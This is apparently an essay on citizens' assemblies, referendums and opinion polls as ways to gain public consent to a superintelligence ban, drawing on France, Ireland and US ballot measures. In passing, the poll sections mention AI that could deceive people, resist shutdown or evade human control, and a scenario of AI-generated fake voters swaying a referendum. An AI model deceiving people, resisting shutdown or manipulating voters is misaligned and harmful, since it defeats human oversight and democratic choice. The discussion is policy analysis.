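The best-known test of whether governments listen to citizens' assemblies is France's Citizens' Convention on Climate. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the yellow-vest protests of 2018, which started over a rise in fuel taxes. He asked its 150 members how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030 while being fair to poorer people. They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and agreed on 149 proposals. They voted down a 150th, which would have cut the working week to 28 hours.

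Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He accepted 146 and rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on large dividends. Ministers and legislators then weakened many of those he had accepted. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. They wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a crime, but got a lesser offence. They also wanted a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution. It never took place because the two houses of Parliament could not agree on the wording.

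*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for governing AI by sortition, says that more than 60 percent of the proposals are now in policy. That would be about 90 proposals, an impressive number for 150 amateurs. But the figure depends on how closely a policy must match a proposal to count. The two-and-a-half-hour rule, for example, counts only if any ban on short flights will do, because the government didn't adopt the one the members asked for. When the members met again in February 2021, before the law had passed, they gave the government's handling of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

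On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use, Macron promised roughly level 2 or 3 and delivered level 1, where the institution uses the recommendations as it likes. Part of the problem was that he could not keep his promise alone, since amending the constitution requires both houses of Parliament and the Senate had promised nothing. An American president who offered to obey an assembly on superintelligence would have the same problem with Congress.

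The convention still changed French law, which is more than many ordinary consultations achieve. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a recurrent complaint that after citizens deliberate and make recommendations, the official response is opaque or never comes. Supporters reply that governments are at fault, not assemblies. They are right, but an assembly that wants to stop a powerful industry needs a government on its side.

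South Korea did better with a simpler question. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against nuclear power, let a deliberative poll decide whether to finish two half-built reactors. After the final session, 59.5 percent of the 471 participants wanted to finish them, and work resumed. It was a choice between two options that the government could carry out by itself, so it could hardly keep half the promise. (Nor could it have skipped the meetings and asked a computer. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to recreate this poll with AI agents based on real participants' survey answers, and they reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how it changed.)

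### Adding a vote by everyone

A representative sample can show what the public would probably think, but it can't give permission on the public's behalf. A surgeon may not operate on a patient without consent, even if a hundred similar patients agreed to the operation. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a related objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). If assembly members change their minds while deliberating, they no longer agree with the people they resemble, and those people are then expected to defer to conclusions they haven't reached themselves.

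A small assembly can also misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 60 percent of the country would oppose building superintelligence after deliberating. A randomly drawn assembly of 100 people would have a majority in favour less than 2 percent of the time. If only 52 percent would oppose it, that would happen about 31 percent of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority would reduce the risk. In an evenly divided country, fewer than one assembly in a thousand would reach two-thirds in favour by chance. But these figures assume that members make up their minds separately, and assemblies are designed for discussion. One persuasive member could sway a whole room, which is another reason to hold several assemblies.

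Ireland deals with the problem of permission by letting everyone vote afterwards. Its constitution can change only by referendum, and since 2012 governments have used assemblies to help decide what to put on the ballot. In the first, a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, 79 percent backed same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, considered the constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64 percent of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason. Many politicians thought this went too far for the country, but a year later 66 percent of voters agreed to repeal the ban.

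Irish voters sometimes reject proposals that follow an assembly. In 2015, on the same day as the marriage vote, 73 percent rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, although the convention had supported it. In March 2024 voters defeated amendments on family and care, with 68 and 74 percent voting against. A citizens' assembly had recommended changes on both subjects, but the government wrote its own text, and some supporters of the assembly's version found the care amendment too weak. These defeats make the Irish method more credible as a way to obtain consent, because they show that voters could refuse.

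An assembly could spend several months writing a referendum question that defined superintelligence and explained what each answer would lead to. Voters would have a clearer choice than the Sanders and Casar bill offers, and a summary of the arguments from people like themselves. But the referendum would also bring back campaigning, advertising and rational ignorance. Voters could rely on the assembly's work instead of studying the issue themselves, but only if they had heard of the assembly and trusted it.

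In the United States, only the states could copy this. Oregon has tried something similar by asking panels of about two dozen voters to study a ballot measure and write a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet. A state that hosts data centres or AI companies could do the same before a vote on superintelligence. If an assembly advised waiting, a legislature could reasonably follow that advice without holding a further vote, but advice to build would need much more public support.

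### An assembly for the whole world

No state or country can give permission for everyone else, so some supporters want an assembly drawn from the world's population. In 2023, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, by Landemore, Sorota and Tang, made an early case for using sortition on AI. Democracy Without Borders recounts that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas later suggested putting a worldwide citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed board members with one. Either change would have given ordinary people real power over OpenAI, but not over its rivals.

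Others have started to build a separate institution. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that began in New York in September 2024, with backing from countries including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. It was due to take up climate first, then AI in early 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make global citizen deliberation and local community assemblies central to international AI governance. DemocracyNext favours sortition but has argued for more attention to local and regional engagement instead.

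Citizens' assemblies can work across languages. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that the European Union has held ten panels with a total of about 2,000 randomly chosen citizens. A further panel of about 150 people finished on November 21, 2026, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on protecting democracy, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). But the members of these panels live under governments that let them speak freely. In a worldwide assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lottery, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The Chinese government could block the lottery or punish members for what they said, and American politicians would object to their country having so few seats.

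In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a more specific role for such an assembly. It would serve as a witness so that rivals in the stag hunt could trust one another. Outside evaluators would check whether companies were keeping to the agreed pace.

It is less clear whether ordinary people are the right witnesses. They could not inspect a data centre or tell from a computer's records what someone had trained on it, so they would have to rely on inspectors. If both governments trusted the inspectors, they would hardly need the assembly, and if they didn't, a thousand laypeople repeating the inspectors' findings might not reassure them. The best reply is that the assembly could act like a jury, which decides whether to believe the people who collected the evidence. Outsiders may trust its verdict because its members gain nothing from it. An assembly could question inspectors in public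 and report when a company or government refused to let them in. It would still struggle with evidence too dangerous to publish, since governments are unlikely to share military secrets with a thousand laypeople.

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* compares the authority of a document written through a global process to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners still invoke. Landemore admits that many countries violate the declaration every day. Human rights can gain ground over decades despite such violations, but a slowdown in AI could fail the first time a major power broke it. Anyone who reported a violation would therefore have to be believed quickly, and by governments with the means to respond.

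## How answering a poll differs from casting a vote

Nobody has held a vote on superintelligence, so claims that the public is for or against it rely on polls. That is risky, because a proposal can be very popular in surveys and still lose a vote. In a 2013 survey, 90 percent of people in Maine wanted background checks on all gun buyers. Three years later, 52 percent of the state's voters rejected a law requiring checks on most private sales.

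One reason for such gaps is that polls and votes count different people. A poll tries to represent all adults, as Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) points out, while a vote counts only those who turn out. Suppose 64 percent of adults want superintelligence banned. If half of them vote and 70 percent of their opponents do, the ban gets 56 percent of the vote. For turnout alone to produce a tie, opponents would have to vote at nearly twice the rate of supporters, such as 80 percent against 45 percent.

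A poll question is also usually short and written by a polling firm or its client, whereas a ballot carries a legal text or an official summary of one. In a presentation, Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, quotes a complaint that California's ballot propositions ran to 60 or 70 words, more than most pollsters will read over the telephone. Pollsters therefore shorten them, and people answer a simpler question than the one on the ballot.

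Unlike a poll, a vote can bind the government. People who answer a poll also have only a few seconds to think, whereas voters have usually lived through months of advertising and news coverage, even if they ignored most of it.

The last difference is who is held accountable for the result. A pollster who gets an election wrong is embarrassed by the official count, but there is no such count to check a misleading poll on superintelligence against. Politicians who call a referendum may lose their jobs over the result, as David Cameron did when he announced his resignation as British prime minister the morning after the country voted to leave the European Union. Voters don't have to justify their choice to anyone, since the ballot is secret, but they do have to live with its consequences.

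### The chance of casting the deciding vote

One vote almost never changes the result, as Downs recognised, so people may not choose more carefully in a real vote than in a poll. Suppose *N* other people vote, each equally likely to go either way. One more vote decides the result only if the others split exactly in half, and for large *N* the probability of that is about √(2/(π*N*)). With 150 million voters, roughly the turnout in an American presidential election, it is about 1 in 15,000.

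That figure holds only if the electorate is perfectly balanced. If each voter's chance of voting yes differs from one half by *d*, the probability of a tie is multiplied by about e^(−2*Nd*²). With 150 million voters, that probability is about 1 in 300,000 if each has a 50.01 percent chance of voting yes, and less than 1 in 10^130 if each has a 50.1 percent chance.

Nobody knows exactly how an electorate leans, so a realistic estimate of one voter's chance of deciding the vote has to average over the possibilities. A voter who thought every result between 40 and 60 percent equally likely would put that chance at about 1 in 30 million.

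One person in a poll of 1,000 moves the published figure by a tenth of a percentage point, far more than one voter can move a national result. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, write that a large election gives each voter "an essentially hypothetical choice". Alger and Laslier note that the chance of deciding the outcome is too small to explain why so many people vote.

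If people vote differently from how they answer polls, it is probably because the campaign changes some minds and some people stay at home, rather than because each person has worked out that a vote matters more than a poll answer. Voters also know that together they are about to change the law, even if none of them can do so alone.

### When a survey answer counts

Economists have studied this problem because governments use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, call a survey question consequential if the person answering thinks the results might influence what an agency does, and cares what it does. Otherwise the question is inconsequential, so every answer leaves that person equally well off, and economic theory cannot predict what they will say.

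On this theory, the chance of influencing the agency can be small as long as it is above zero. An advisory referendum should therefore produce the same votes as a binding one if a majority makes the government more likely to act.

*Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2009) reviews experiments that tested this, including several at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. Visitors voted on whether everyone in the room would pay a fixed price and receive a ticket stub from a famous game. For some groups, the majority's decision was final. For others, it took effect only if a coin landed heads. The remaining groups knew that no money would change hands. The table gives the percentage who voted yes.

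| Ticket stub and price | Binding vote | 50% chance of binding | Hypothetical vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football, $5 | 33 | 32 | 84 |
| Football, $10 | 19 | 20 | 75 |
| Baseball, $10 | 46 | 48 | 60 |

The groups were small, with 52 to 96 people in each, but people who might have to pay voted much like people who certainly would. When the baseball vote had a 20 percent chance of taking effect, 44 percent voted yes, about the same as in the binding vote.

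In an experiment closer to an ordinary opinion survey, students voted on whether everyone in their group would pay for a recycling container on campus. Those who knew only that the organisers would treat their votes as advice voted much like those whose decision was binding. When the vote was purely hypothetical, students seemed willing to pay about twice as much.

These results are somewhat reassuring about polls, because a survey can produce realistic answers without binding anyone. But the longest odds anyone faced in the Tucson experiments were one in five, and the chance that a national poll will change the law on superintelligence is surely much smaller. People may not calculate such odds, though. In a survey about an Iowa lake, fewer than 7 percent of respondents thought their answers would have no effect on policy.

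People may answer a poll insincerely even when their answers could affect policy. Someone who wants strict safety tests but no ban might tell a pollster that she supports a ban, hoping to frighten Congress into a compromise. Poe and Vossler explain that, in theory, people are certain to vote honestly only when the result applies to everyone and does not affect which other proposals they will be offered later. A poll on superintelligence fails the second condition because politicians could respond to it with various milder laws.

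The Tucson voters also knew the price. Many people in the hypothetical groups apparently ignored the $5 cost printed in the question. The downsides of banning superintelligence, such as slower medical progress, are much harder to estimate, and a pollster may not mention them.

### Voting to make a moral point

People sometimes vote for a cause because supporting it feels right, whatever they expect the vote to achieve. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, call this expressive voting and contrast it with instrumental voting, which aims only to influence the result. A rich voter might back a higher tax on the rich partly because her vote will almost certainly not decide whether the tax passes, and she gets the satisfaction of being generous either way.

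Feddersen and colleagues argue that large elections have a moral bias, meaning that the option voters consider more ethical can win even if most people would prefer the other for themselves. As voters' chance of casting the deciding vote falls, ethical feelings influence their choice more, relative to self-interest. People with strong ethical feelings are also more likely to vote. The team's laboratory experiments supported the theory.

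*Voting when money and morals conflict* (Tyran, 2004) found evidence against the idea that moral votes are common because a single vote is unlikely to cost the voter money. Participants voted on a proposal to tax everyone in the experiment and give the money away. If the idea were right, people who thought their own vote was unlikely to matter should have been the most likely to support the proposal, but this did not explain how they voted. An earlier version of the paper still reported that expressive voting, or voting to express one's values, was common. Expectations about the result seemed to change how rewarding a moral vote felt, rather than its expected cost.

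Voters on either side of the superintelligence question could feel virtuous, one for wanting to protect her children from extinction and another for wanting to save people who are dying now. If such feelings drive answers to polls, they could also drive votes, so a referendum would not necessarily make people more practical. Sceptics who dismiss polls because answering them has no consequences should have similar doubts about large elections. A supporter of the 2025 Statement could reasonably answer that a vote ought to register moral objections to risking everyone's life.

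### Surveys that matched real votes

Some surveys have predicted votes very well. Vossler and Kerkvliet (*A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, 2003) studied a referendum in Corvallis, Oregon, on raising property taxes to improve the riverfront. They asked people how they would vote, then counted only the answers of people who had voted, according to records. The survey matched the result, and the estimated amount people were willing to pay did not differ significantly between the survey and the referendum.

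*Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003), a second study in Corvallis, compared a survey with a real vote on a tax to buy open space. The two matched only when the researchers counted undecided people as opponents. Counted that way, the survey estimated that the average household was willing to pay $49.67, close to the $48.89 implied by the vote. Leaving out the undecided raised the survey estimate to $75.43.

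Poe and Vossler also describe a survey in North Scituate, a village in Rhode Island, about bringing in a public water supply. In the survey, 48.4 percent of respondents supported it at a cost of $250 a quarter. In the binding referendum that followed, 45.7 percent voted yes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These were local projects with a definite price, and people could picture a riverfront or a water pipe. The villagers of North Scituate knew that their survey would help a committee decide what to do next. A national poll on superintelligence has none of these advantages, and its respondents have no experience of what they are judging.

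A poll on superintelligence has one advantage over polls on more personal subjects, because few people are likely to be ashamed of either answer. People may hide some of their political views from an interviewer, so Funk (2013), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, compared 184 Swiss referendums with surveys taken afterwards.

### Why large majorities shrink

The best evidence on American ballot measures comes from Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides, who compared the results of about 200 measures with estimates of state opinion on the same subjects. Interviewed in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022), Robinson puts the correlation at 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would mean that opinion perfectly predicted the vote. Polls therefore help predict how people will vote, but large majorities in polls tend to shrink at the ballot box,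 whichever side they favour. Gun control does worse on the ballot than in surveys, and so do conservative proposals to require parents' consent before a minor has an abortion.

Nevada is an extreme case of the gap between polls and votes. An estimated 86 percent of its residents supported background checks for all gun sales, including those at gun shows and over the internet. In 2016 the ballot asked whether to amend chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes to prohibit gun sales and transfers without a check, "except in certain circumstances". The measure passed with 50.4 percent of the vote.

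Robinson and his co-authors suspected that voters are wary of change, a tendency known as status quo bias, and tested this with survey experiments in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (2023). Support fell when the question made clear that a yes would change current law. Most of the people who moved had been unsure or only weakly in favour. Official ballot language sometimes had just as large an effect, although the researchers could not say why. Neither change in wording accounted for the whole gap between polls and votes.

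Some loss of support between a poll and a vote is probably unavoidable. A proposal that scores 86 percent in a survey may owe part of its lead to a flattering question, and a more neutral question would lower its score. But some popular proposals keep their support when people vote. In Maine, 86 percent of voters supported a ban on foreign spending in their elections, according to The Fulcrum, compared with 79 percent for a similar idea in a national survey.

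People disagree about whether polls or votes better reflect public opinion. After Nate Cohn of the New York Times argued that background checks were less popular than surveys suggested, a contributor to The Hill replied that the surveys were more trustworthy than the ballot results. Robinson thinks the truth is somewhere in between. For the argument about consent, though, the vote is the better measure, because people who vote no have refused permission, even if they told a pollster a month earlier that they liked the idea.

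### What happened in Maine and California

Polls put support for Maine's 2016 background-check measure at 66 percent in March, 61 percent in September and 52 percent in late October, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*. The measure got 48.2 percent of the vote on election day.

The details of the law probably explain its defeat better than money does, since supporters spent $7.2 million and opponents only $1.3 million. Gun Owners of Maine argued that lending a neighbour a rifle at home for the next morning's hunt would be a crime, and that returning it would be another. The group told voters that even if they favoured background checks, this bill was "fatally flawed". In a television advertisement, a county sheriff also said the law would make criminals of honest people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Maine rejects expanded gun background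 checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016). The newspaper also pointed to the state's gun culture and low rate of gun crime.

Some of the earlier support may have rested on a misunderstanding of existing law. In a national survey by Yale researchers that January, 41 percent of Americans thought federal law already required a check for every gun purchase. For them, supporting background checks meant keeping what they believed was current law. People could likewise tell pollsters they support safety rules for superintelligence that they assume already exist.

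Maine's voters have supported at least one gun law. In 2025, two years after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston, 63 percent approved a measure to keep guns from people in crisis, according to the Maine Gun Safety Coalition's *ERPO Ballot Result Highlights*.

California's Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food, had 61 percent support in September 2012. Another poll two weeks later found 48 percent, according to PR Watch's *California GMO Labeling Supporters Confront $41 Million Opposition and 13-Point Poll Slide*. By the end of October it led by only 44 percent to 42, according to Neon Tommy's *Prop 37 Recap* (2012). It lost with just under 49 percent of the vote. If nobody who had already decided changed sides, undecided voters went against it by about two to one.

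This time the opponents raised more money: $45.6 million, including $8.1 million from the seed company Monsanto, against the supporters' $8.9 million. Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012) blamed the defeat on both the opponents' campaign and the supporters' failure to write and explain the law properly. Food Safety News' *Why Did Proposition 37 Fail?* (2012) argued that supporters had tried to frighten people about food that scientists considered safe, and that voters grew suspicious when experts said so.

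*Lessons from the California GM Labeling Proposition* (Zilberman, Kaplan and colleagues, 2013) offers a simple model of how such a campaign works. A voter says yes if labels are worth more to her than she expects them to add to her food bill. The measure passes if this is true of the median voter, the one in the middle when all voters are ranked by how much they would pay for labels. Suppose the labels are worth $60 a year to her and she expects them to cost $20. If advertisements convince her that they will cost $100, she will vote no without changing her mind about genetically modified food.

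An AI company fighting a ban could do the same. It would only have to persuade people that the ban would take away something they wanted, such as a cancer drug or a chatbot they used every day, without persuading them that superintelligence was safe. The broad definition in the Sanders and Casar bill would provide plenty of examples like the borrowed rifle. Supporters of a ban would at least have stronger scientific backing than California's labelling campaign had, since several of the best-known AI researchers share their fears.

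### AI in a ballot campaign

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman (not OpenAI's Sam Altman) writes that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent. It can draft the law, help organise signature collection and tailor a message to each voter. The savings could be considerable, since supporters in Maine paid $572,000 to collect signatures, or more than $9 for each one the law required.

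David Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where secretive backers use AI to exploit anxiety about immigration. The system drafts an initiative for mass deportations and gathers the signatures in days. It fills online forums with posts from invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers, who argue for the initiative in local dialects. The measure passes with 58 percent. Altman calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and prefers one of "Augmented Deliberation", in which AI helps citizens think. To bring that about, he proposes watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

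David Altman's scenario is invented, and one of his real examples, the 2016 Brexit referendum, is weak because it took place years before modern chatbots. But a vote on superintelligence would be unusually exposed to the danger he describes, because the companies with the most to lose would also own the best tools of persuasion. Even without fake voters, a slight bias in a chatbot's answers could matter in a close race if millions of people asked it how to vote, and outsiders would struggle to detect that bias without the audits Altman recommends.

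The same chatbot could also help voters become informed by explaining a 70-word legal question in plain language and answering follow-up questions at any hour. A poorly funded campaign for a ban could use AI to draft a better law than its volunteers could write alone.

### Reading a 64 percent poll as a forecast

Suppose 64 percent of Americans tell a pollster that they want superintelligence banned until someone shows it is safe. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone could put the figure about three points too high or too low. If the pollster also left out undecided people, and they made up 15 percent of the sample, only 54 percent of everyone interviewed supported the ban.

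The campaign is a bigger uncertainty. Between September and election day, support fell by about 13 points in Maine and 12 in California. A similar fall would leave the ban with 51 or 52 percent, too close to call. A gap as large as Nevada's 36 points would defeat it, but Nevada started from a much larger majority, and large majorities tend to shrink the most. A poll taken years before any vote is an especially poor guide. *Who Changes Their Minds?* found that the first poll on a California proposition was only weakly related to the result.

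All of this assumes that people would be voting to impose a ban. If a moratorium were already in force and the ballot asked whether to lift it, voters who disliked change or distrusted the wording would vote no. To end the moratorium, the companies would need to win over a large part of the 64 percent. The same poll is therefore weak evidence that Americans would vote for a ban, but fairly good evidence that they would refuse to end one.

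## What polls on superintelligence can and cannot tell policymakers

The 64 percent in the last example comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute released with the 2025 Statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, reports the results. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It told them that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, a description close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence.

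The 64 percent figure combines two answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent said developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. If a company proved that its system was safe and controllable, the second group's condition would be met, and support for a ban could fall to less than a third. Neither answer mentions public consent, so the survey supports the Statement's scientific condition but doesn't test its public one.

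Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that only 5 percent support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, counting just the people who wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette counts 16 percent as "bought in" to superhuman AI because it also includes people who would let companies develop it through normal business processes. That fairly describes what companies do now, so 16 percent may be the better estimate of support for the status quo, though still a small minority.

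Respondents could support several approaches at once. Slow, heavily regulated development had the support of 73 percent, and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had the support of 64 percent, so at least 37 percent backed both. Those who backed both may want a pause first and slow development later, but nobody can tell from their answers which they would choose if they could have only one.

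In a Bryson Gillette poll, people who scored higher on a test of what AI can already do were more opposed to superhuman AI. Among the highest scorers, 72 percent thought nobody should build it before confirming its safety, if ever, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. The test covered whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so anyone who had heard the warnings had an advantage. This makes the result a less convincing reply to critics who blame opposition on ignorance. By contrast, 46 percent of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development.

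### Polls since the Statement

In September 2026, a week after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. But the question covered both the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI and its permanent ban on superintelligence, so the poll can't show how many people support the permanent ban on its own.

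Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of that month. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Sixty-one percent expected people to keep little or no control over it. The question was about companies, so some of the 58 percent might accept a government project.

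Opposition seems to have grown a lot since 2018. In a survey that year by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), 31 percent of Americans supported developing machines that could do almost all economically important tasks better than the median person, and 27 percent opposed it. The definition was different and many people chose a neutral answer, so the real shift may be smaller than it appears.

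Pollsters with no position on AI policy have mostly asked broader questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of their surveys for the website Our World in Data. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. The table includes results from three of these surveys, by the Pew Research Center, Gallup and Quinnipiac University. It also includes a later Quinnipiac poll, figures on regulation from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, and an AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

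| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 3,270 adults, May 2026 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | Nearly 40% more harm, 9% more good |
| Quinnipiac, from Roser | 1,397 adults, March 2026 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
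| Quinnipiac, from Roser | Adults, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 68% too little |
| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders | Adults, September 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

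Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which partly explains why so few of their respondents were positive. Wording matters even more for extreme risks. Roser takes Quinnipiac's result to mean that 73 percent of Americans believe AI might threaten humanity's survival, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks very unlikely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

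Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also different from disliking it. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people. 57 percent thought AI was advancing too fast, but 44 percent were optimistic about its future and 41 percent were pessimistic.

The trend is clearer for 2026 than for earlier years. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then barely moved until this summer. Gallup found attitudes improving for two years before they worsened this year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 31 percent thought AI did more harm than good in 2025. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that views also turned more negative in Pew's latest survey, of 5,273 adults in October.

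### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries in another Gallup study, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. People in rich countries where many use AI every day tended to be more afraid of its future effects. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", as quoted in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

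People in China are among the most enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos questions people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

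These surveys asked about AI in general, and people who like AI may still oppose superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60 percent of British respondents favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Without similar polls in China, India or Nigeria, nobody can say whether most of the world would consent to superintelligence, even if they know what most Americans think.

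### Whom people want to decide

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators came a close second, followed by independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. Technology companies came first among respondents who scored worst on a test of what they knew about AI's abilities. A public vote was not among the four most popular choices.

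Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults a similar question in March and April 2025, through a panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Respondents said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

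That survey's list of options included neither scientific organisations nor a public vote, so neither could come first. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but it is also the natural answer for someone who wants a referendum or thinks nobody should run such systems. Neither supporters of the 2025 Statement nor their critics can therefore cite these surveys as evidence of whether people want to decide for themselves. A pollster could find out by asking whether Congress, scientists or voters should have the final say on superintelligence.

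Many Americans are also unsure which level of government should lead on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from February and March 2026, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent chose the states, but a third did not know.

### How the choice of options can decide the result

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It asked them to choose between three policies, two at a time. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording:

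- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no requirements of their own, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **A ban.** It would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones. Developers could resume only after more research had proved that such systems would be safe.
- **Mandatory standards.** Companies would have to put safety and security measures in their most advanced models, including guardrails to prevent anyone from using them to make biological weapons and to stop the models from evading human control.

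| Choice | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| Standards or ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |

A campaigner for a ban who could write the ballot would put the ban against no regulation and win easily, while an AI company that wanted to defeat the ban would put it against standards. Neither would have to change voters' minds, because at least 42 percent of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards, and their votes would decide the result.

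These voters are consistent. Most people seem to like standards best, a ban second and no regulation least, and each result in the table fits that order. Standards are a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head-to-head. If voters chose between two of the policies and then between the winner and the third, standards would win whichever pair came first. Whoever writes the ballot has the most power when it offers only two choices, but even then could not make "no regulation" win.

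Which poll result is relevant also depends on the law already in place. As long as Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, a ban would replace something fairly close to no regulation, so the 63 percent figure is the relevant one. If Congress first passed mandatory standards, the public would be choosing between a ban and those standards, and the ban lost that comparison by three to one. A company that feared a ban would therefore have a good reason to support a milder law quickly.

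However, the wording favored the option for standards. That option described guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control, but people disagree about whether anyone can build such guardrails for superintelligence. The ban would probably have done better if the standards option had said that companies must try to keep control but might fail. The ban was also much broader than the one in the 2025 Statement, because it covered any system more powerful than today's. Respondents could not choose a ban on superintelligence together with standards for all other AI.

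On another question in the survey, which was closer to the Statement, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8 percent disagreed. So the 21 percent who chose the ban over standards are a poor measure of how many people want to delay superintelligence.

The institute tried the same experiment with data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, 57 percent of respondents wanted to ban new ones from their community, compared with 38 percent when the alternative included rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters mainly object to a lack of rules. That is a sensible reading of both experiments, but the rules in the data centre experiment included protection for workers' jobs, which may have attracted some people on its own.

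### Opinions that people form during the interview

Many people answer questions they have never thought about. In a 1970s experiment, interviewers in Cincinnati asked about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it.

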